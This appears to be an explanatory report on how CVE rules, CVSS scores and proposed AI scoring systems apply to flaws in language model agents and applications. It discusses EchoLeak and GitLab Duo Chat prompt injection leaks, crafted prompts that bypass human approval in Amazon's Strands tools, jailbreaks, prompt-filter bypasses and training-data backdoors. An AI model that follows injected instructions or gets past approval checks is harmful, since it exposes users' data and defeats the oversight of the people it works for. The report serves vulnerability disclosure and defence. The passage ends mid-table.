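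Even with these definitions, one supplier can score similar flaws quite differently. Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a set of tools for AI agents, had two flaws, one in its shell tool and one in its Python tool, that let a crafted prompt bypass human approval of an action. Both records date from August 2026.

| Flaw | User interaction | Attack complexity in CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
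| Shell tool, CVE-2026-18733 | Required (active in 4.0) | Low | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| Python tool, CVE-2026-78379 | None | High | 8.1 | 9.2 |

A security team that sorted its work by CVSS score would repair the shell tool first under version 3.1 and the Python tool first under version 4.0. The descriptions do not explain why only one of the attacks needs a user's participation.

Attack complexity is also difficult to judge. Low complexity means that the attacker "can expect repeatable success", according to the CVSS 3.1 definition that OffSeq reproduces. The attack on GitLab's Duo Chat worked about one time in three. An attacker who could send such prompts directly might automate ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about 98% of the time, and a low complexity rating would be reasonable. That rating would be harder to justify if each attempt required another employee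 to open another document. In the 9.8 example, changing complexity from low to high reduces the score to 8.1.

### Proposals for AI-specific scores

Some researchers think CVSS needs replacing or extending for AI. Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks against LLMs*, scored 56 attacks on language models with several existing systems and found that the scores varied little. They concluded that many of the properties these systems measure fit such attacks poorly. However, each score was an average of ratings from three language models, so some of the uniformity may come from the raters.

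OWASP is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Version 0.5, a 2025 draft, combines the CVSS base score with a second score for the agent. To get the second score, an analyst rates ten features of the agent, such as its autonomy, access to tools and use of memory, at 0, 0.5 or 1 each and adds up the ratings. The final score is the average of the two scores, multiplied by a factor of up to 1 that depends on how far exploitation has progressed.

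This accounts for the greater harm that an injected instruction does in an agent with many tools, which CVSS handles poorly. But averaging can rank a server takeover below a leaked system prompt, which is the wrong order for most security teams. Suppose a simple chatbot has a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8 that lets anyone take over its server, and its agent features add up to 2. With a multiplier of 1, its AIVSS score is 5.9. A highly autonomous agent that only leaks its system prompt, with a CVSS score of 4.3 and an agent score of 9, gets about 6.7 with the same multiplier.

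The addition also reflects features of the whole agent, so every flaw in that agent has the same amount added to its score, which does not help the developer choose which flaw to repair first. An analyst who can't decide whether asking a question counts as user interaction may find it just as hard to rate an agent's autonomy.

CVSS already lets an organisation adjust the base score for its own deployment, using environmental metrics. If the organisation runs the vulnerable code in a sandbox that reduces all three impacts from high to low, the score in the 9.8 example falls to 7.3. Adjusting the score this way addresses part of the same problem as AIVSS without a new system, but each organisation has to know which tools and data its application can reach.

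A new scoring formula would not correct inconsistent judgements about impact. VulnCheck gave 3.7 to a flaw in veans, a tool that supplies project information to coding agents, because it rated the impacts as low and the attack as complex. Yet the record in CIRCL describes injected instructions that could make an agent run commands. INCIBE gave 8.7 under CVSS 4.0 to a flaw in the Millie chatbot, which GCVE describes as letting users evade its restrictions and get prohibited information. A flaw in MoviePilot that lets an attacker run any command on the host machine has the same score.

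The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability within the next 30 days. Neither CVSS base scores nor the agent ratings in AIVSS estimate how likely an attack is. The MoviePilot vulnerability has a high severity score, but vuln.today lists its EPSS probability as 1.0%.

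## What rules decide whether a flaw gets a CVE identifier?

Under version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's operational rules, in force since 25 August 2026, a CNA decides whether a vulnerability exists, whether to assign a CVE identifier, and how many to assign. The rules set no minimum severity score, so a flaw's score does not decide whether it gets an identifier.

Capitalised words show how binding each rule is. MUST and MUST NOT mark obligations, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT mark recommendations, and MAY leaves the choice to the CNA. The table lists the main steps.

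| Question | What follows | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Does the behaviour have a security impact? | If not, the CNA SHOULD NOT call it a vulnerability | 4.1.2 |
| Does the supplier accept that it is a vulnerability? | If so, other CNAs SHOULD agree | 4.1.1 |
| Does it come from an insecure default setting? | If so, the CNA SHOULD normally call it a vulnerability | 4.1.3 |
| Which CNA has the most appropriate scope? | That CNA MUST get the first chance to assign | 4.2.1.1 |
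| Is there reasonable evidence, and is the flaw public or likely to become so? | If so, a CNA with suitable scope SHOULD assign | 4.2.2.1 |
| Is the answer still unclear after a good-faith effort? | The CNA SHOULD assign | 4.4.3 |
| Can developers fix two flaws separately? | If so, the CNA SHOULD assign two identifiers | 4.2.11 |
| Will anyone disclose the flaw? | If not, the CNA MUST reject the identifier | 4.2.4 |

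The steps for recognising a vulnerability are mostly recommendations, so two CNAs can both follow the rules and still disagree about whether the same behaviour is a vulnerability. The mandatory rules mainly cover who decides first, how to count vulnerabilities and when to publish. Only the CVE Board can grant an exception to the rules, and it can revoke the status of a CNA that repeatedly breaks them.

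### Deciding whether a vulnerability exists

The CVE programme's definition of a vulnerability includes violations of an "explicit or implicit security policy", so a supplier need not have written the policy down. For example, EchoLeak let an outsider's email make Copilot reveal company files, which violates an implicit policy even if no published rule forbids it.

The security impact in rule 4.1.2 could be greater access for an attacker or reduced availability for everyone else. The impact depends on what the attacker could already do. For example, Langflow's code checker let people who weren't logged in take control of the server, but it let logged-in users do little that they couldn't do already.

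Under rule 4.1.1, other CNAs SHOULD agree with a supplier that admits a vulnerability, but no equivalent rule applies to a supplier that denies one. The difference makes sense because a supplier usually knows its product best but has more reason to play down a flaw than to invent one.

Version 4.2.0 expanded the rule on insecure defaults. The CVE Program's previous version, from May 2025, simply recommended treating them as vulnerabilities. Rule 4.1.3 keeps that recommendation and adds guidance for harder cases:

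- The CNA MUST make a reasonable effort to understand the default settings.
- It SHOULD find a vulnerability if a default allows direct exploitation, or causes surprising behaviour that the documentation doesn't properly explain.
- It MAY decide that a default is not a vulnerability if the default is consistently well documented and widely known.
- It SHOULD NOT blame the product for a well-documented change that an authorised user made to the defaults.

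Ruflo's default deployment exposed its tool bridge without a login, which fits the description of direct exploitation. Ruflo also changed the default to fix the problem, which is another reason for CNAs to agree that there was a vulnerability (4.1.3.6). The guidance doesn't settle what to do about a default that is both well documented and directly exploitable, so the CNA has to use its judgement.

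Other rules exclude things people might mistake for vulnerabilities. General-purpose malicious code never qualifies (4.1.7). A hostile PyTorch model file presumably doesn't either, although the loader that runs its code can qualify. Updating a dependency doesn't qualify (4.1.11), so if an application's new release only replaces a vulnerable copy of PyTorch, its advisory SHOULD cite the identifier for the PyTorch flaw. A flood of requests that overwhelms a server SHOULD NOT count, but a CNA MAY treat a lack of common defences against such floods as a vulnerability (4.1.5). Rule 4.1.6 limits when a way around an imperfect detection method, such as a prompt injection filter, can get an identifier.

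Some CNAs publish their own criteria based on these rules. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, a CNA for software written in Erlang and related languages, sets four conditions. The flaw must be in released software, an attacker must be able to trigger it, it must harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and it must break a security property the system is designed to enforce. The foundation also considers whether the attack works against users who follow the documentation.

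These criteria are easier to apply than the programme's, but narrower. The foundation quotes a definition that covers only weaknesses in "computational logic" and doesn't mention implicit policies. Under that wording, a CNA could more easily dismiss a model's tendency to follow injected instructions.

### Deciding whether to assign an identifier

Rule 4.2.2.1 requires reasonable evidence rather than proof. GitLab assigned an identifier to the flaw in Duo Chat even though the attack usually failed.

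The same rule depends on actual or expected disclosure, which gives suppliers some control over whether a flaw gets an identifier. A supplier that quietly repairs a flaw in its own hosted service may never have to assign it one. However, under Rule 4.2.2.2, a CNA SHOULD disclose a flaw and assign an identifier if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the CNA and the supplier needs to act or assess their risk. EchoLeak could have caused significant harm, so it qualified even though Microsoft's customers had nothing to install. But this rule is also only a recommendation, and a supplier that is a CNA is the first to judge how much harm is significant.

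A CNA MUST NOT decide whether to assign an identifier based solely on the type of technology, such as cloud services, AI or machine learning (4.2.3). A supplier therefore can't refuse an identifier just because the flaw is in an AI product, but it can still refuse on the grounds that the behaviour has no security impact.

When a CNA can't reach a clear decision, it SHOULD assign an identifier so that people can identify and discuss the issue, even if it is only "Vulnerability-like" (4.4.3). If a consensus develops about such issues, the programme MUST consider updating its rules (4.4.4). Rule 4.4.3 favours assigning identifiers to unfamiliar flaws in language model applications, but it applies only when the CNA itself is unsure. A supplier acting as the CNA can therefore refuse if it is confident that its product works correctly.

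Neither the lack of a fix (4.2.7) nor the end of a product's support is a reason to refuse an identifier. CNAs SHOULD still assign identifiers to flaws that researchers find in Flowise, for example. If none of the affected products still receives fixes, the record MUST carry a tag for unsupported products (4.2.17.1). Software that was never publicly available SHOULD NOT get identifiers (4.2.10). This excludes many language model applications that companies build only for their own staff.

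### The right of first refusal

The CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the supplier, has the "right of first refusal". If it refuses to assign an identifier, the next step depends on whether the flaw is public. Under the CVE Program's glossary, a flaw is publicly disclosed once "non-trivial information" about it is publicly available. Publishing a software update is usually enough, so an open-source developer can disclose a flaw just by releasing the code that fixes it.

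If the flaw is public, the CNA has 72 hours to respond (4.2.1.2). If it declines, doesn't reply, or has announced in advance that it won't assign, a Root MUST decide whether a vulnerability exists. A Root that finds one MUST direct another CNA to assign an identifier within 72 hours of learning about the refusal. An identifier could therefore follow about six days after the original request.

These deadlines don't apply if the flaw isn't public (4.2.1.3). If a CNA rejects a request because it sees no vulnerability, the requester MUST use the dispute procedure. Until August 2026, this was also the only option when the CNA agreed that a vulnerability existed but chose not to assign an identifier. Under version 4.2.0, a requester in that situation that is itself a CNA with suitable scope MAY now assign the identifier or ask a CNA of Last Resort to do so.

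The difference gives a researcher a reason to publish early after a refusal, because once the flaw is public, a decision is due by a deadline. Early publication can expose users before a fix is ready. The August change reduces this incentive only where the supplier admits the flaw.

A decision may take longer than the rules suggest. MITRE, as a CNA of Last Resort, handles a refused request like any other submission and prioritises it against the rest of its backlog. According to the CVE Board's minutes, a pilot called "dibs" is meant to speed up assignment for public flaws.

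A supplier can also lose its right of first refusal. Under rule 3.2.4.2, new in version 4.2.0, a CNA MUST offer a way to request an identifier without accepting terms that would obstruct assignment or publication. If a supplier takes reports only through a bug bounty programme that forbids researchers to publish anything, it effectively waives its right, and a researcher MAY go to another CNA.

### Counting flaws and products

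The number of identifiers depends mainly on whether developers can fix the flaws separately. In the glossary, a vulnerability is independently fixable if developers can fix it without fixing a separate vulnerability. CNAs SHOULD give each independently fixable flaw its own identifier (4.2.11), and MUST NOT give two identifiers to flaws that depend fully on each other (4.2.15). For example, if a program writes past the end of its memory only because it calculated a size wrongly, the two errors count as one vulnerability.

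Two flaws can be separate vulnerabilities even when an attack needs both. A reliable attack on vLLM needed both the leaked memory address and the decoder error, but they are separate vulnerabilities by this test because developers can fix either one without fixing the other.

When several products contain the same vulnerable code, the CNA MUST NOT assign more than one identifier to the flaw (4.2.13). If each supplier made the same mistake in its own code, the CNA SHOULD assign a separate identifier to each case. A common design error, such as running model-generated code without a sandbox, can therefore produce many identifiers. Liu and colleagues' study of such errors led to 13 identifiers.

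Rule 4.2.14 covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functions or follow its specification. The CNA has to check whether there is a secure way to do this. For example, a library might let application developers run Python either in a sandbox or directly on the server. Each known application that runs it directly on the server and is vulnerable as a result MUST get its own identifier, because its developers could have used the sandbox. If the library offers no secure option, the CNA MUST assign a single identifier, since changing the applications' settings wouldn't help.

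CNAs often have to count before they know all the facts, so the rules include defaults for uncertain cases.

| What the CNA can't determine | Default | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whether developers can fix two flaws separately | One identifier | 4.2.12 |
| Whether several products share the vulnerable code | Different identifiers | 4.2.13 |
| Whether products could use another product's functions securely | One identifier for each known vulnerable product | 4.2.14 |

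By default, CNAs assign fewer identifiers for related flaws but more when several products are involved. A likely reason for separating products is that people could misread a shared identifier if one product had a fix and the other did not. CNAs can correct mistakes by splitting or merging identifiers. After merging, they MUST reject the redundant ones (4.5.3.8).

Duplicates also occur when two people report the same flaw separately, as happened with Vanna.AI. A new rule in version 4.2.0 says that CNAs SHOULD coordinate with other appropriate CNAs before assigning an identifier to a public flaw (4.2.16.9).

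### The tag for hosted services

The programme counts services as products, so a flaw can get an identifier even if customers never install the software. If all known affected products exist only as fully hosted services, the record MUST carry the "exclusively-hosted-service" tag (5.1.11.1). If customers can also install an affected product on their own machines, the CNA MUST NOT use the tag.

EchoLeak's record has the tag, but the flaw in GitLab's Duo Chat would not qualify because many organisations run GitLab themselves. A patch team can use the tag to skip records that don't require it to install a fix. A security team may still want to read them, since the supplier's fix doesn't show whether an attacker had already taken the customer's data.

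### Assigning an identifier and disclosing a flaw

A CNA can assign an identifier while the flaw is still secret. The record is then "reserved", which lets the researcher and supplier use the same number while they work on a fix and in their first public announcement.

The programme does not require any particular disclosure policy (3.2.6), so one CNA may wait months for a supplier to finish a fix while another publishes after a few weeks. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) advises suppliers to define a process for assigning identifiers alongside their processes for assessing and repairing flaws.

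After a CNA assigns an identifier, the CNA or someone else MUST disclose the flaw, or the CNA MUST reject the identifier (4.2.4). A CNA MUST NOT assign an identifier if it doesn't intend to disclose the flaw and nobody else has disclosed it or is likely to (4.2.5). A supplier therefore can't use CVE identifiers as private reference numbers for flaws it plans to keep secret.

After a CNA makes an identifier public, it SHOULD publish the record within 24 hours and MUST do so within 72 hours. If someone else reveals the identifier, the CNA SHOULD publish the record within 72 hours of finding out. The flaw can't be first announced in the record alone, so the record's public reference MUST exist by the time the record appears (5.3.1).

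Separately from the CVE rules, Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer to notify a national response team and ENISA when attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The Act, adopted in 2024, set this duty to start on 11 September 2026 and most of its other requirements to start on 11 December 2027. A report doesn't require a CVE identifier, so a manufacturer may have to notify the authorities before any CNA has assigned one. Most flaws with CVE identifiers don't trigger the duty, because nobody is known to be exploiting them.

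### Disputes and rejected records

Anyone can dispute a decision about a vulnerability, an identifier or a record's content (4.6.1). In the first version of its dispute policy, the CVE Program (2022) gave a CNA three business days to acknowledge a dispute and normally another five to decide it. A party who disagreed could go to the Root and then the Top-Level Root. The Council of Roots, made up of the Top-Level Roots, could then choose to make a final decision. The CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2025) acknowledges that many people found the process opaque and reports that the CVE Board approved a revised policy with clearer guidelines on 2 July 2025.

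A dispute over curl, an open-source tool for transferring data, took much longer than the original deadlines allowed. The curl project is a CNA and had published 57 identifiers without a dispute. Curl's *a CVE dispute* describes the case, which concerned how curl checks the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. In rare circumstances, curl accepted a certificate that didn't match the site's name. This could happen only if the name began with a dot, which the internet's naming system doesn't allow, so an attacker would normally have needed access to the victim's machine to make the name work.

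The curl project fixed the bug in December 2025 but refused to assign an identifier, and the researcher took the case to MITRE. MITRE contacted the project on 10 February 2026, then asked for its reasons again on 28 May and 15 June. The project gave much the same answer each time and linked to the same public discussion. MITRE upheld the refusal on 24 June, 134 days after first contacting the project.

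The curl project refused an identifier because an attack required a series of highly unlikely conditions. It also argues that needless identifiers create work for security teams around the world, since it estimates that its library has about 30 billion installations. This is a reasonable concern about a flaw that almost nobody could encounter, but the rules don't list the extra work as a ground for refusing an identifier, and MITRE's decision doesn't mention it. MITRE agreed with the project that the bug was not a vulnerability because an attack required a local attacker with privileges. The case also shows that a patch for a bug does not prove the bug was a vulnerability, which the 2022 dispute policy also states.

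Suppliers don't always win disputes over CVE identifiers. The CVE Board has discussed a case in which another CNA challenged a supplier's decision on behalf of a researcher. MITRE put the two CNAs in contact, and the challenger eventually published the record.

When people disagree about a public record, a CNA can mark it as disputed and MUST explain why (4.5.3.10). The identifier remains valid. A CNA can instead reject the record, for instance if it duplicates another or no vulnerability exists. A rejected record stays on the public list so that people know not to use its identifier.

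runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), by CVE Board member Tod Beardsley, counts how often this happens.

| Year in the identifier | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 31,103 | 38,912 | 40,480 |
| Rejected before publication | 517 | 547 | 1,545 |
| Rejected after publication, with no dispute | 69 | 108 | 85 |
| Rejected after a dispute | 17 | 82 | 18 |
| Still disputed when counted | 126 | 105 | 120 |

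Most rejected identifiers never had a published record, typically because a CNA reserved a number and then didn't need it. Only about 0.25% of the 2025 records were published and later rejected. Most disputed records from 2023 and 2025 remained in place, but more than 40% of those from 2024 were rejected. These figures don't show how often people challenge a refusal, because a case like curl's never produces a published record.

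Members of the CVE Board disagree about how to handle records that remain disputed permanently. Some suggested that a group with varied perspectives should make a final decision. Others preferred to keep showing both sides so that users could judge for themselves. Showing both sides preserves information, but patch teams still have to decide whether to install an update.

### An invented case

Suppose a researcher examines an open-source spreadsheet assistant whose volunteer maintainer is not a CNA. One feature draws charts by running Python code from a language model directly on the server. Another evaluates formulas by running text from the spreadsheet's cells as Python code, without involving the model. Either feature would let someone who supplies a question or a file run code on the server. Three other products include copies of both features: a desktop program, a plug-in for a chat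 service and a hosted reporting service.

Both features give an outsider access they didn't have before, so the flaws have a security impact. If the maintainer agrees that they are vulnerabilities, CNAs SHOULD accept that. The chart feature's use of a language model is not in itself a reason to treat it differently from the formula feature.

The researcher then needs a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) to assign the identifiers. If the company that makes the desktop program is a CNA, it could assign them because the flaws affect its own product. It would have to let the maintainer decide first only if the maintainer were also a CNA (4.2.16.6). If no other CNA covers the assistant, the researcher sends the request to a CNA of Last Resort, such as MITRE.

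MITRE prefers that the maintainer request the CVE identifier, but accepts a request from the researcher if the maintainer is unwilling or can't be reached. The researcher must identify the affected product, describe the type of flaw or its impact, and state a good-faith belief that the flaw is valid and has no identifier yet. MITRE may advise on how many identifiers to assign, but it leaves the researcher and maintainer to agree on a disclosure date.

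The two flaws should get two identifiers because each needs its own fix. Sandboxing the model's code would not change how the assistant evaluates formulas, and repairing the formula feature would leave the charts exposed. The three other products share the vulnerable code, so all four products share these two identifiers instead of getting eight. The records should not carry the hosted-service tag, because people can install the assistant, the desktop program and the plug-in.

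MITRE can reserve CVE identifiers while the maintainer works on the fixes, but it won't publish the records until the flaws are public. A maintainer who puts the corrected code in a public repository before writing an advisory may reveal the flaws sooner than intended. The records may lack severity scores and CWE entries. MITRE explains that adding these takes a lot of work for an outsider, so it usually prioritizes covering more vulnerabilities.

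Small changes to the facts would lead to different results.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Both features use one faulty function, and correcting it repairs both | One identifier |
| The desktop program's developers made the same chart mistake in their own code | A third identifier, for the desktop program |
| All four products exist only as hosted services | Two identifiers, with the hosted-service tag |
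| The first fix for the chart feature leaves part of the flaw in place | The CNA MAY use the existing identifier or assign a new one (4.2.8) |
| The maintainer is a CNA and refuses after the flaws become public | A Root decides whether they are vulnerabilities |

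## When does prompt injection or model misbehaviour qualify?

The flaws in the invented spreadsheet assistant were easy to classify because its code ran text from outside sources as a program. Classification is harder when the only fault is that a model follows an instruction hidden in a cell. The CVE Program's rules do not mention prompt injection or jailbreaks, so a CNA has to decide whether this behaviour is a vulnerability and, if so, whether it belongs to the model or the application.

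### NVIDIA's case for leaving models out

A detailed argument for blaming the application comes from NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. NVIDIA describes a model as a file of numbers that other software loads and uses. In its view, most proposals to give a model an identifier are really about something else, such as a flaw in the surrounding software, tampering in the supply chain, or a statistical habit that all models share. NVIDIA suggests asking two questions about each proposal:

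1. Has the model failed at its intended job of turning inputs into outputs, in a way that violates a security property?
2. Is the problem specific to this model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it?

NVIDIA thinks prompt injection and model misbehaviour almost never qualify. In model extraction, for example, an attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to build a copy. The model answers each query normally, and the mistake is in the service, which allowed unlimited queries or returned too much detail, such as the exact probability of each possible answer. NVIDIA reasons the same way about jailbreaks and attacks that reveal training data. If a model file runs code when a program loads it, NVIDIA attributes the flaw to the file format or the framework, which is also how the PyTorch identifiers were assigned.

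NVIDIA compares these attacks to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker who can't see a database's contents extracts them one bit at a time through carefully chosen queries. The database executes the queries correctly. The flaw is in the web application that let them through, so the application gets the CVE identifier.

The comparison is right to point to the application's developer, who can change what the model reads and which tools it can use. It is weaker on how to fix the problem, because language models have no equivalent of parameterised queries. NVIDIA faults applications for failing to detect malicious queries, but detection is one of the least reliable defences against prompt injection. Its argument is stronger if the fix is to limit the model's access.

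The argument is weakest where the application depends entirely on the model's output. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a model reads an image of a stop sign as a speed limit sign after an alteration too small for people to notice. NVIDIA blames the application for not detecting or limiting such inputs. But an application that uses the model to read signs can't tell that the reading is wrong unless it can check it against a map or another sensor.

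NVIDIA allows one exception, for deliberate poisoning. An attacker can add malicious examples to a model's training data to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a certain trigger activates it. A CVE identifier would help users in this case because the poisoned weights are a particular file that they can identify and replace. Even so, NVIDIA thinks checking where data and models come from is often the better approach.

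### The case for giving models identifiers

NVIDIA's summary of the CVE definition covers weaknesses that harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. It omits behaviours that let someone violate a security policy, the part of the definition most likely to cover a model. NVIDIA also describes CVE identifiers as a way to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses", although under rule 4.2.7 CNAs SHOULD assign them whether or not a fix exists. No rule requires a flaw to be unique to one product.

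Spring and colleagues cite CVE-2004-2761, which covers the MD5 algorithm, as a precedent. MD5 computes a short fingerprint of a file, and researchers found ways to make two different files with the same fingerprint. The flaw affected every product that relied on MD5, and no patch could repair the algorithm. The CVE Program now cites this identifier in rule 4.1.13, under which CNAs MAY recognise new vulnerabilities that arise from changes over time, such as faster computers.

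Identifiers also exist for flaws in protocols such as Bluetooth, which define how devices communicate. Spring and colleagues note that giving a protocol flaw a single identifier makes clear that the protocol's designers are responsible for fixing it. They also expect identifiers for machine learning flaws to improve communication between the researchers who know these flaws well and the security teams that run the affected systems. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* likewise calls for new standards for AI vulnerabilities to become part of the CVE Program.

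The MD5 precedent only partly fits language models. MD5 is a single published algorithm that gives the same result everywhere, and developers could replace it with a stronger one. A company that stops using one language model because of prompt injection will find the same weakness in the next. Jailbreaks also depend on wording and model version, so a record for every successful prompt would soon be out of date, while a single record for all of them would give security teams nothing to act on. NVIDIA's question about whether an identifier would help users is therefore worth asking, even though the rules don't require it.

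If the model's behaviour counts as a vulnerability, the CNA can use rule 4.2.14 to decide whether the vulnerability is in the model or the application, by asking whether there was a secure way to use the model. The spreadsheet service's developer could have denied the model access to other customers' data, so a leak of that data is a vulnerability in the service. An application that only reads road signs may have no secure way to use its model. The shared problem would then get a single identifier under the rule, which is close to what Spring and colleagues had in mind. On this reading, NVIDIA is right about most language model applications with tools, but not about every use of a model.

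### The CVE AI Working Group

The CVE Program has been trying to write guidance on these questions since 2024. Minutes from the CVE Program (2024) show that its AI Working Group began as a few extra meetings after a conference. By August 2024 the group was meeting regularly, and members of the CVE Board asked whether they should have voted on creating it. The Board then requested a charter.

By December the group had 30 members and had prepared a survey on which AI flaws were "CVE-able". According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024), one Board member thought guidance was urgent because outside organisations might otherwise define the scope of CVE identifiers for AI inconsistently.

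The survey asked members about specific cases in which they would assign an identifier. The CVE Board heard on 22 January 2025 that the results were "surprisingly mixed". The minutes give no figures, but one likely source of confusion they mention is that the group was still working out how to distinguish models, systems, architecture and parameters in its guidance. When two people disagree about whether "an AI vulnerability" qualifies, one may mean a server and the other the weights it loads.

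The group planned to review the first draft of a playbook on 12 May 2025, along with a proposal to tag AI-related records (CVE Program, 2025). On 1 October, it presented the CVE Board with a draft for organisations that release products with AI features. The draft covered prompt injection and the deserialization of model files. The group emphasised that most problems arise in applications rather than in models, a view NVIDIA shares. Board members discussed the need for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits. They had not decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

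Keller, in *No CVE, no problem?*, an article for the security company Zafran, reports an early conclusion by the group that prompt injection generally shouldn't receive an identifier if it only gets past a detector, but can receive one if it produces a familiar security problem, such as exposing personal data. This account is second-hand, but the distinction fits the existing rules well.

The CVE Program does not appear to have published a final playbook as of early December 2026. The rules that took effect in August 2026 contain no criteria specific to prompt injection, so CNAs must still use the general criteria.

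### Getting past an imperfect defence

Under Rule 4.1.6, the general rule most relevant to prompt filters, CNAs SHOULD NOT treat the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" as a vulnerability. Exceptions include cases where the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation contains a specific vulnerability.

Getting past a prompt filter by rewording an instruction does not normally qualify for a CVE identifier on its own. A filter will always miss some hostile prompts, just as antivirus software will always miss some malicious files, and an identifier for every miss would give users nothing definite to patch.

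Rule 4.1.6 applies less clearly to model refusals, because a model's trained tendency to refuse certain requests is imperfect but may not be a detection technique or an exploit mitigation. A CNA that thinks the rule doesn't cover refusals can often reach the same result under rule 4.1.2, because a jailbreak that only produces forbidden text has no security impact.

The exception for fundamentally ineffective techniques could be read too broadly. Attackers can reword instructions endlessly, so a researcher might argue that every prompt filter is fundamentally ineffective and every bypass is a vulnerability. The rule would then exclude almost nothing, because it covers defences that attackers are assumed to get past sometimes. The exception makes more sense for a filter that stops hardly anything, such as one that searches for a single English phrase.

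A specific defect is easier to recognise because nobody has to decide how good a prompt filter ought to be. Suppose a filter checks the user's question but skips attached files because of a coding mistake. The developer can correct the mistake, and a CVE record can list the affected versions.

Rule 4.1.6 also concerns only the bypass, not what the attacker does next. Researchers got past Flowise's list of forbidden code patterns and ran code on the server. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier and exposed company files. A CNA can separate the bypass from its consequences by imagining the application without the filter. If an outsider could then read someone else's data, the application has a vulnerability whether or not the filter works.

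A bypass can also qualify if it violates a security claim made by the supplier. Rule 4.4 lists violations of a security "policy or claim" among the matters that CNAs have to judge. Under rule 4.1.4, physical attacks on a device normally don't count as vulnerabilities, but they can if the supplier claims to defend against them, for instance by erasing a phone's data after several failed logins. The rules don't apply this reasoning to AI, but it is easy to extend. If a supplier states that its agent can't send email without the user's approval, and injected text makes the agent do so, the supplier's statement defines the boundary that failed. The approval bypasses in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools were flaws of this kind. A general statement that a model is "safe" is too vague to test in the same way.

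Rule 4.1.13 also mentions changing attitudes, using the example of sending data without encryption, which was once ordinary practice. If people came to rely on model refusals as a security control, CNAs could use this rule to reconsider jailbreaks.

### What suppliers accept

Suppliers that are CNAs usually make the first decision on whether an issue qualifies, so their policies matter. OpenAI (2025) published its CVE assignment policy on 20 November 2025. The policy covers technical vulnerabilities that could compromise OpenAI's systems, data or distributed software. It excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities", including jailbreaks, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and policy bypasses, and directs people to report them through other channels.

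The policy doesn't mention prompt injection. An injection that steals a user's files could presumably count as a technical vulnerability, because it compromises confidentiality. But the policy has further limits:

- OpenAI generally assigns identifiers for software it distributes, and generally doesn't reserve them for flaws on its own servers.
- It assigns them only to exploitable flaws that it considers important.
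- It doesn't assign them for misconfigurations or for defence-in-depth fixes, which strengthen one layer of protection among several.

Excluding jailbreaks is easy to defend under rule 4.1.2. The other limits are harder to reconcile with the CVE rules, which set no minimum severity and recommend treating insecure default settings as vulnerabilities. The limit on server flaws could also conflict with rule 4.2.3 if OpenAI refused an identifier only because a service was in the cloud. The word "generally" leaves room for exceptions.

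Publishing the policy may also weaken OpenAI's control over these decisions. A researcher who wants a CVE ID for a publicly disclosed flaw in one of OpenAI's servers could argue that the policy counts as an advance refusal, and a refusal sends the decision to a Root (4.2.1.2).

Microsoft decided in June 2024 to issue identifiers for cloud flaws that require no action from customers, and Google made a similar announcement, according to CVE Program notes from that December. This helps explain why EchoLeak has an identifier, though the same leak in ChatGPT might not get one. Keller cites seven ChatGPT flaws that attackers might use to obtain personal data as examples of cases that typically receive no identifier.

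Most other evidence about suppliers comes from their policies on receiving and rewarding reports. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities, taken from product lists by the research firm Gartner. They searched for each company's disclosure policy, bug bounty programme or security contact. Of these companies, 64% had some channel for reporting vulnerabilities, but only 18% (48 companies) explicitly mentioned AI issues. About half of model providers did.

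Piao and colleagues also counted how often policies accepted or excluded particular kinds of report.

| Kind of report | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Failure of authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small but show a clear pattern. Companies almost always accept reports of familiar security failures, regardless of AI's role, but are much less likely to accept reports about a model's output. Most accept reports of prompt injection, perhaps because it can cause either kind of problem. Companies are keen to hear about model extraction because it threatens their own property, which makes it an exception to NVIDIA's view that models merely behave as designed.

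The companies' reasons for excluding reports resemble NVIDIA's arguments and the CVE rules. Google pointed out that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Seven companies described the behaviour as expected, and eight wanted evidence of real impact. Meta excluded problems that researchers can't reproduce consistently, which would also rule out some real leaks, such as the one in GitLab's Duo Chat that occurred only some of the time.

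Google has a separate reporting channel for abuse risks, Anthropic invites reports about safety problems in Claude, and Microsoft has published a table for rating the severity of AI flaws. None of this shows that a report would get a CVE identifier, because a company can pay for a jailbreak report to improve its model without considering the jailbreak a vulnerability. Piao and colleagues collected policy changes up to August 2025, so some companies may have changed their positions since.

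The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) can also publish such problems in its Vulnerability Notes, which have their own numbers beginning with "VU#". Spring and colleagues explain that some notes cover several CVE identifiers and others cover problems outside the CVE Program's scope. The notes therefore suit a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, because no single supplier could publish a complete warning about it. But a note about a jailbreak does not show that any CNA has accepted it as a vulnerability, so readers have to check whether the note also lists a CVE identifier.

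### Five reports about one service

Suppose the spreadsheet service is publicly available and its supplier is a CNA. It receives five reports.

| Report | Should it get an identifier? | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
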